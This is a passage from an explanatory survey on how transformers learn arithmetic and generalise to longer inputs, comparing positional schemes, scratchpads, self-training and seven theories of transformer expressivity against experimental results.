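of the two digits' vectors. This identifies the pair and so determines its product. The network stores these pairs at different positions, and the heads in the second layer collect the ones they need. For the answer digit at place 2, they attend to positions that hold the pairs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, and to others that hold the pairs behind the carry. A simple linear formula could recover the running sum $\hat c_k$ from the network's internal vectors much more accurately than from those of the network with standard training.

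The standard network first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then place 2, and never learned places 3 to 6. The highest digit is easy because it depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers, a shortcut that Dziri and colleagues had also found. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers multiplying a 40-digit number by a single digit learn the answer from both ends inward, even when its digits appear in a scrambled order, so the learning order doesn't come from the order in which the digits are written.

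To test whether the running sum was the missing piece, Bai and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h - \hat c_k\big)^2$$

Just before the network writes digit $k$, a linear formula trained along with it computes the number $z_k^h$ from the output of second-layer head $h$. The extra term encourages the head to encode the running sum. With this term, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps.

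Neither remedy gives the network more computation at inference, so the failure on products of this size comes from optimisation. Bai and colleagues describe the network as stuck in a local optimum, where the loss on the remaining digits still produces gradients but no longer falls.

Putting spaces between digits can also help transformers learn multiplication, without intermediate labels. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products, chosen so that products with many carries were common. Without spaces between the digits, the network got 1% right. With them, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even though the format without spaces had only one run. The researchers suggest that without spaces, the vector at each answer digit has to represent that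 digit and predict the next one, while a space provides a position that only has to predict the next digit. That explanation is untested, and the spaces also give the network more positions to compute with.

In the best of these networks, the vector at the space before an answer digit encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. Satariyan and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another product. The other product had a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same sum of digit products at that place. For one middle digit, the answer changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases, even though another layer followed. The remaining errors were almost all off by one, as we would expect from a slightly wrong carry.

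### Matching digits by place

Training fails differently on two-number addition, where networks usually fit the training lengths but break down on longer numbers. *Rational Transductors* (2026) trained a standard transformer, with a learned vector for each position, on sums of 10 to 40 digits, and the model got 0% right at 100 digits.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that lining up the digits is harder for a transformer than adding them. Their *Abacus embeddings* number the digits within each number, so digits in the same place, such as the units digits of both inputs and the answer, get the same positional vector. In training, the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100 so that the vectors for later places also get trained. Networks trained with these embeddings on numbers of up to 20 digits reached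 up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

Cho, Cha and colleagues independently proposed almost the same scheme in *Position Coupling* (2024). The table gives the longest sums on which their one-layer, four-head networks had a median accuracy above 95%.

| Longest training sum | Longest sum solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits (the longest tested) |

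Networks without positional encoding, or with ordinary learned positions that started at a random number, did not generalise well. Random starting points are therefore not enough, and the improvement must come from matching the digits' places.

Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer with two heads can add numbers of up to $2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$ digits using vectors of $d$ entries, which is 1,022 digits for $d = 37$. The trained heads work much like the constructed ones, with one collecting the two digits at the current place and the other computing the carry from the place before.

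The second head needs only three digits because the network writes the answer lowest digit first. In 653 + 49 = 702, the tens digits add up to 5 + 4 = 9, which isn't enough to tell whether a carry goes to the hundreds. But the network has already written 0 as the answer's tens digit, so the total there was 10 and a 1 is carried. Each answer digit therefore also serves as an intermediate result, however long the chain of carries is. When none of the numbers were reversed, the small networks did slightly worse even on the lengths they were trained on.

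For two-number addition, the evidence suggests that the problem is the positional signal. Fixing it requires someone who already knows which digits belong together. Adding layers doesn't replace that knowledge, and six-layer networks generalised slightly worse than those with one to five layers. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

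### Writing out the running totals

Matched positions are not enough when the number of digits to combine at each place also grows. To add 30 numbers in one pass, the network has to attend to 30 digits for each place. If it writes a running total in a scratchpad after each number, every step adds just two numbers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) tested scratchpads and matched positions separately and together. They trained on sums of two to ten numbers and products of two numbers, with up to ten digits in each number.

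| Task | Neither | Matched positions only | Scratchpad only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding many numbers | training sizes only | training sizes only | barely 13 numbers of 12 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits |
| Multiplying two numbers | fails even at training sizes | works only if one number is short | some success at 12 × 12 digits | 20 × 15 digits |

The multiplication scratchpad first lists the products of one number with each digit of the other, then adds them one at a time. Median accuracy was at least 78.55% up to 20 × 15 digits. Without a scratchpad, the network doesn't even learn to multiply numbers of the sizes it was trained on, so missing steps are the first obstacle and positions the second. Adding many numbers requires overcoming both obstacles only for larger problems.

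Errors compound over a long written calculation, as Dziri and colleagues argued, but the error rate per step can be very small. The largest sums here take 1,023 correct tokens in a row, and a two-layer network with two heads per layer solved at least 90% of them. If errors are independent, that requires an accuracy of about 99.99% per token.

A scratchpad helps only if each written step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model that splits 983 × 43 into six simple products and gets all six right. It then has to add them in one step and answers 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model scored 0.0% overall on multi-digit multiplication.

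Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distant dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and have little to do with multiplication. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are arranged in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A cellular automaton with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of two to six bits, made no errors on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. A small transformer learned the single steps equally well but failed when repeating them on larger grids. Wei attributes the failure to softmax, whose weights depend on the size of the grid. This fits what we know about dispersion, but two models without softmax attention also failed, so softmax can't be the whole cause.

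The automaton had the same help as the one that learned parity, and the grid already contains every digit product. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a network could find the steps from the answers alone.

### Training on the network's own answers

A network that works slightly beyond its training lengths can produce its own training examples of longer sums. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on correct sums of up to 16 digits, written lowest digit first. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. These networks had no positional encoding, so long sums do not require matched positions if the training lengths keep growing.

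Wrong answers can accumulate from round to round. With the digits in the usual order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Most of the wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers clearly shorter than the longest in the same batch. Starting from 10 digits, the network then kept its accuracy above 98% up to 70 digits.

For multiplication with written steps, the unfiltered method started from 5 × 5 digits and reached only 13.7% accuracy at 6 × 6 digits after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five networks in parallel and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. Combined with the length filter, this vote gave nearly perfect accuracy up to 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds.

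The method depends on how far the first network generalises. In the setup of *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a length-filtered version of the method gained at most one digit. Extending the training data worked much better when longer answers were made by joining the answers for shorter blocks of digits, which the network could already add. After eight rounds, the network could add numbers of up to 23 digits, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

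## Nineteen tasks and seven theories: which predictions hold

Carry chains, drifting attention peaks and sharp minima each explain failures on one or two tasks. A general theory of transformers should predict which tasks they can solve, including tasks that weren't used to develop it. Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven such theories predict for nineteen tasks, proving new results where the literature had no answer. They then trained transformers on the tasks to see which predictions held.

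### What each theory assumes

The first six theories concern expressivity, and only sensitivity concerns learnability.

- The star-free theory assumes hard attention and a causal mask. Such transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which can depend on the order of symbols but not on periodic counts, such as whether a number is even.
- AC0 assumes hard attention without a mask.
- TC0 assumes soft attention with limited precision.
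- C-RASP is the counting language that also predicts which automata transformers can extend to longer inputs. It assumes that every head averages evenly over the positions so far, so a program can only count symbols and compare the counts.
- MPC (massively parallel computation) treats positions as machines that exchange a limited amount of data in each round and can compute anything in between. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough.
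- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles) cuts the input in two and limits what can pass from the first part to the second. A task is easy if a summary of fixed size and a fixed number of retrieved tokens are enough at every length.
- Sensitivity is Hahn and Rofin's theory, in which a yes-or-no task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length.

The tasks range from checking whether all bits are ones to graph connectivity. They include *induction*, in which the network finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol that followed it. In b d c a b a, the last symbol is a, and the earlier a is followed by b, so the answer is b. With two hops, the network repeats the step from that b. The earlier b is followed by d, so the answer is d.

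The theories conflict on twelve of the nineteen tasks. For example, BAPO predicts that parity is easy because the first part of the input only has to pass on one bit, and that majority is hard because the first part has to pass on a count that grows with the input's length.

### How often the predictions were right

In the main experiment, every network had four layers, four heads, vectors of 256 entries and rotary positional encoding. Altabaa and colleagues trained each one at a single size between 8 and 256, with 256 to 65,536 examples and five random seeds. A task counted as easy if any of these runs reached 90% at size 256, on a scale where always giving the best constant answer scores 0. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a score of 90% means 95% of answers are right.

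A separate test measured length generalisation. The networks trained on a mix of inputs of sizes 8 to 32 and were then tested on sizes up to 256. Three network sizes and nine positional encodings gave 27 configurations, again with five seeds each, so 135 networks were trained per task. A task counted as easy if at least one of them stayed above the threshold at every size. This test left out the three lookup tasks because it covered only the first 20 positions, while the theories' predictions concern lookups anywhere in the input.

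The table shows the number of correct predictions. The column for pretrained models refers to an experiment described below. The last row gives the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | Tasks predicted easy | Right at the training size (of 19) | Right on longer inputs (of 16) | Right for pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 7 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 8 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
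| AC0 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity (9 tasks only) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "Hard" every time | 0 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best among the theories, but at the training size it beat the star-free theory by only one task. The suite also contains groups of similar tasks, such as induction with one, two and three hops, so a theory that misjudges one of them often misjudges several. TC0 and MPC did worse than simply predicting failure on every task, and for pretrained models every theory did worse than that. Sensitivity was right on only 6 of the 19 tasks, but it makes predictions for only nine of them.

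### Why "hard" predictions held more often

At the training size, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions across all seven theories were right (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" predictions (57%). Part of this gap arises because the networks failed on 11 of the 19 tasks, so a random "hard" prediction would be right 58% of the time.

The theories also differ in what they mean by an "easy" prediction. TC0 is an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so placing a task in TC0 only means that a transformer might be able to represent it. C-RASP and the star-free theory give constructions, but training may not find them. For example, a known three-layer construction solves two-hop induction, but these four-layer networks learned the task only at size 8. They never learned three-hop induction, for which three layers are also enough.

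A theory can also correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong reason. Four theories predicted the failure on parity, three of them because hard attention or counting cannot express it. But the obstacle was learning, since the networks could not fit even eight-bit parity strings. On binary addition, accuracy varied widely between seeds and was still improving with more data at the larger sizes, which also suggests a failure of learning. So do the results on edge existence (checking whether a list of links contains a given link), which the networks learned only with denser labels and the question placed first. One configuration trained that way stayed accurate from the training lengths up to 256.

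Some predictions are wrong because the theory and the experiment use different tasks. For addition, the theories model a network that checks a proposed sum. If all the bits are random, the proposed sum of two eight-bit numbers is right only once in 512 cases, so flipping one bit rarely changes the answer. The average sensitivity is close to zero, and the sensitivity theory predicts an easy task. The trained networks had to write out the sum, starting with the highest bit, which can depend on every bit of both numbers. Their failure is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

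The scoring can matter as much. In the 2026 study of 125 automata, transformers without positional encoding generalized to bracket strings of limited depth far longer than those in training, as C-RASP predicts. They did not in the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, where the network had to name every symbol that could legally come next at each of 513 positions, and one mistake made the whole string count as wrong. A network that was right at 99.9% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 60% of such strings right. Training in these experiments was also short, at 1,120 steps.

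### What counting leaves out

The theories based on hard attention make the wrong prediction for majority, because a head that attends to one position cannot count. C-RASP's heads can only count, so it wrongly predicted that lookup and one-hop induction are hard. The trained networks learned both at every size.

A simple argument shows why lookup is a problem for counting. Suppose a program keeps $s$ counts while reading $n$ bits. Each count lies between 0 and $n$, so there are at most $(n+1)^s$ possible sets of counts. But any two different strings give different answers to some lookup question, so the program has to tell all $2^n$ strings apart:

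$$(n+1)^s \ge 2^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \ge \frac{n}{\log_2(n+1)}$$

For 256 bits this is 32 counts, which a network with 256 entries per vector could hold. But the number keeps growing with $n$, so no fixed program works at every length.

Ordinary softmax attention computes its scores from the query, so it needs no separate preparation for each possible query. Altabaa and colleagues proved that one softmax head can retrieve an item from among $2^m$ stored items using vectors of $m+2$ entries, while a C-RASP program needs a size of at least order $2^m/m$. With 1,024 items, that is 12 entries against roughly a hundred counts. They also trained networks whose heads could only average evenly, as C-RASP assumes, and these did much worse on many of the tasks. C-RASP is the best predictor in the comparison, even though its model of attention is clearly too simple.

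It was also wrong about one-kind brackets of unlimited depth at the training size, but the rotary encoding that all those networks used may have caused that failure. The task needs only a comparison of two counts. In the length test, a network without positional encoding that trained on at most 32 bracket pairs was still accurate at 256, though that was one run out of 135.

### From short programs to length generalisation

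C-RASP descends from RASP, a programming language that Weiss and co-authors designed in 2021 to match the parts of a transformer. A line of RASP either changes each position separately or lets each position select others by a yes-or-no test and combine their values. There are no loops, because the number of layers is fixed. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, defined a restricted version, RASP-L, which limits how programs can use positions. They conjectured that a transformer which has fully learned its training data will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

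1. One transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
3. The training data contradict every shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

The simplest example is counting from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A program can do this at any length by starting at the first endpoint, adding 1 at each step and stopping at the second. Networks whose longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect at lengths up to 150. The endpoints have to vary because of the third condition. If every training sequence ended at 50, the rule "stop at 50" would fit the data and be shorter than the rule "stop at the second endpoint".

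Zhou and colleagues also found input and scratchpad formats in which parity and addition have short RASP-L programs, and with these formats transformers worked on longer inputs for both tasks. A badly chosen scratchpad made it harder for them to find the most frequent symbol in a list. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern in other tasks. Transformers extend to longer inputs when they sort a list or copy a list without repeats, but not when they copy a list with repeats.

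The conjecture leaves out dispersion, because Zhou and colleagues let the parameters be infinite, so that softmax can saturate at any length. Sorting is also less reliable than the list suggests. Some of Gatmiry and colleagues' networks learned a sorting method that fails on longer lists, although the same architecture can represent one that works. Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. They expect a large transformer with random parameters to mix many computations together, with no particular tendency to find the short one.

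### A proof for an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised form of training. For each length $n$, the learner chooses a transformer that is as simple as possible among those that are right on every input up to length $n/2$. The complexity penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the parameters. It also discourages attention between distant positions, because positions that never occur together in the training inputs could otherwise attend to each other by accident.

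The theorem states that, beyond some length, every chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to the full length $n$ if and only if a *limit transformer* can solve the task. A limit transformer is a single transformer with unlimited context, fixed precision and periodic positional encodings. It can otherwise use position only through the distance between two tokens, up to some maximum distance.

A limit on complexity leaves only finitely many distinct algorithms, and each wrong one fails on some input. Once training covers inputs of that length, the learner can no longer choose that algorithm, so eventually only correct ones remain.

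A task qualifies if a C-RASP program solves it, since these programs translate into limit transformers. To show that a task does not qualify, Huang and colleagues count how much information has to cross from one half of the input to the other. A C-RASP program passes on a fixed number of counts, which takes only order $\log n$ bits. Checking nested brackets of two kinds can take $n$ bits. If the first half consists of $n$ opening brackets, the second half must repeat their kinds in reverse order, so checking it requires the whole first half.

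*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that all the tasks in the study by Zhou and colleagues lie in TC0, although transformers extend only some of them to longer inputs. Expressibility in C-RASP, with some positional operations added, is much better at separating the tasks that transformers extend from those they don't. But the guarantee that transformers will extend a C-RASP task is asymptotic, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) stresses. It applies once the training inputs are long enough, without specifying how long that is. It also assumes that training finds the simplest transformer that fits the data, which gradient descent does not search for.

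### How long the training inputs must be

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that for one-layer C-RASP programs whose numbers are at most $T$, a learner that picks the simplest program fitting the data needs all strings up to a length of order $T^2$ to generalize to longer strings. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with $K$ heads, the required length grows like $T^{O(K)}$.

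No such formula can exist for two-layer programs in general. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* by writing equations as C-RASP programs. The number of times each letter occurs in a string gives the value of a variable, and the program accepts the string only if these values solve the equations. A program whose equations have no solution accepts no strings. If a computable formula gave a sufficient training length, we could test every string up to that length and find out whether any given system of equations has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this.

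A short equation can have an enormous smallest solution. The smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy $x^2 - 61y^2 = 1$ are $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. On strings of up to a billion letters, a program that encodes this equation behaves exactly like one that rejects everything.

The result applies even to a learner that sees every string up to the training length and fits them all perfectly, so better training cannot avoid it. But it concerns the worst case, and few useful tasks have behaviour that appears only in strings beyond the training length. Yang and colleagues also found that a bound does exist for transformers with fixed precision, where the necessary length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

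### A few long strings can beat many short ones

The length of the training strings also affects how many examples a network needs. Suppose the task is to report whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. Among random strings of 15 letters, only about three in a million contain them all, so a training set of a hundred thousand could have no "yes" examples. Among random strings of 50 letters, about 60% contain them all.

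*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* turns this into a general bound for transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding. Such a network behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state after leaving it, so it changes state only a limited number of times on any string. Let $C$ bound the number of state changes that matter when comparing the trained network with the right one, and suppose each letter of an $s$-letter alphabet is equally likely. With $N$ random training strings of length up to $K$, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

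$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(K, \tfrac{1}{s}) \ge C\big]$$

Here $B$ depends on the sizes of the two networks, and $a_C(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$. With two letters and $C = 10$, it is 0.001 at $K = 10$ and 0.59 at $K = 20$. Doubling the string length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, and the total number of letters by a factor of about 300. At $K = 40$ the chance is already nearly 1, so lengthening the strings further helps little, and adding examples helps more.

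Experiments with ordinary gradient training on three families of tasks, including the alphabet task, agreed with this pattern on strings five times as long as the training strings. More complex tasks needed more and longer training strings, but network size mattered little. The study kept only runs that fitted their training data perfectly, so it does not cover tasks like parity, where the difficulty is fitting the data. The bound also contains constants too large to give useful numbers at ordinary precision, and fixed-precision transformers cannot express majority for strings of every length.

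### How many examples a short program needs

A related question is how many examples are enough when the test inputs are no longer than the training inputs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that draws all of a transformer's parameters at random until the transformer fits the training data. If a C-RASP program solves the task, a small transformer can run it, and a large transformer can contain the small one while its other parameters stay mostly free, so correct solutions are relatively common among the random draws.

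The number of examples needed for an error below $\varepsilon$ grows like $Ld/\varepsilon$ for a network with $L$ layers and vectors of $d$ entries, instead of the $Ld^2/\varepsilon$ that comes from counting parameters. The program for one kind of bracket has seven operations, so the bound applies to any network with at least seven layers. The paper has no experiments, and its learner searches very differently from gradient descent.

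### A bias towards cheap algorithms

Simplicity can also mean a short running time. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, studied transformers whose width goes to infinity. These can approximate any function, so expressivity doesn't limit which tasks they can learn. But in a standard version of this limit, the trained network's answer follows from a formula that compares the new input with the training examples. For inputs of length $T$, a computer can estimate this answer in time that grows like $T^3$. The network therefore can't learn a task that needs more time than that, because the estimate would then solve the task faster than is possible. Under a further assumption about how finite networks approach the limit, the exponent drops to 2.

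Davidovich and Ringel use a demanding definition of learning a task. The network trains on inputs up to some size, and may then see at most a fixed number of extra examples for each tenfold increase in size. They allow these examples because attention spreads out on longer inputs, so even a network with the right method may need some adjustment.

In their experiments, transformers met this standard on induction and sorting, and on average when searching for a three-symbol string. They did not meet it on shortest paths, on finding the minimum cut that splits a network in two, or on parsing a formal grammar. The bound explains only the parsing failure, because the other two tasks have algorithms fast enough to fall within it, as Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge. Parity is an even clearer case of a failure the bound doesn't explain, since it takes only $T$ steps and transformers still fail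 to learn it.

Other evidence suggests that the bias comes from particular components of the standard design. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed activation functions in the feed-forward blocks and the attention with functions fitted to a task. They then froze these functions and trained new networks from scratch. The networks learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast, and on several tasks their results were much more consistent across seeds. Most of the gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than the standard one. A task that is hard for standard transformers can therefore be hard because of their activation functions, which none of the seven theories take into account.

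### Pretrained models in one pass

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts described each task in words and gave three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, at least one model reached the 90% threshold at size 128 on only two of the seventeen tasks: checking whether all bits are ones and whether a list contains a given link. The models did fairly well on majority and lookup at small sizes but not at larger ones.

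The small networks showed almost the reverse pattern, learning majority and lookup but not the search for a link. In the lookup task, though, they received each position as its own token, while the language models had to find "position 97" in an unnumbered row of symbols. That probably requires counting, which would make the task much harder. Tokenization and training data also differ, and none of the seven theories includes either.

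With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most settings up to size 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition and one lookup task, which asks whether three given positions all contain ones. The demanding answer format probably caused the bracket failures. On addition, 3% to 25% of answers, depending on the format, hit the token limit and counted as wrong.

Stronger models than these five are now available. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.4 mini, is a small model from March 2026. The results therefore do not show how many of these tasks the best models of late 2026 can solve in one pass.

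### What the limits mean for models that write out steps

All seven theories concern a single pass through the network. With a scratchpad and enough steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, and the limits then apply to each step instead of the whole task. In graph connectivity, for example, a transformer that follows one link at a time only has to find the next link at each step.

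Small transformers learned one-hop induction at every size but failed at two hops beyond size 8. A model that writes down where each hop lands never needs more than one hop per forward pass. The formats that Zhou and colleagues found for parity and addition work similarly, because a short program can compute the next step even when the whole answer needs a longer one. The same theories can therefore help us choose a scratchpad if we apply them to the next token the model writes.

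Retrieval matters more when a transformer writes out intermediate steps, because each step has to find the right earlier token in a growing text. A head whose attention disperses or drifts with length will eventually make mistakes, even if each step is easy in a short text. Theories that leave out retrieval, as C-RASP does, are least reliable here. Long calculations also use many tokens, and a limit on depth can become a lower bound on the number of steps, as in Amiri and colleagues' result on scratchpads for parity.
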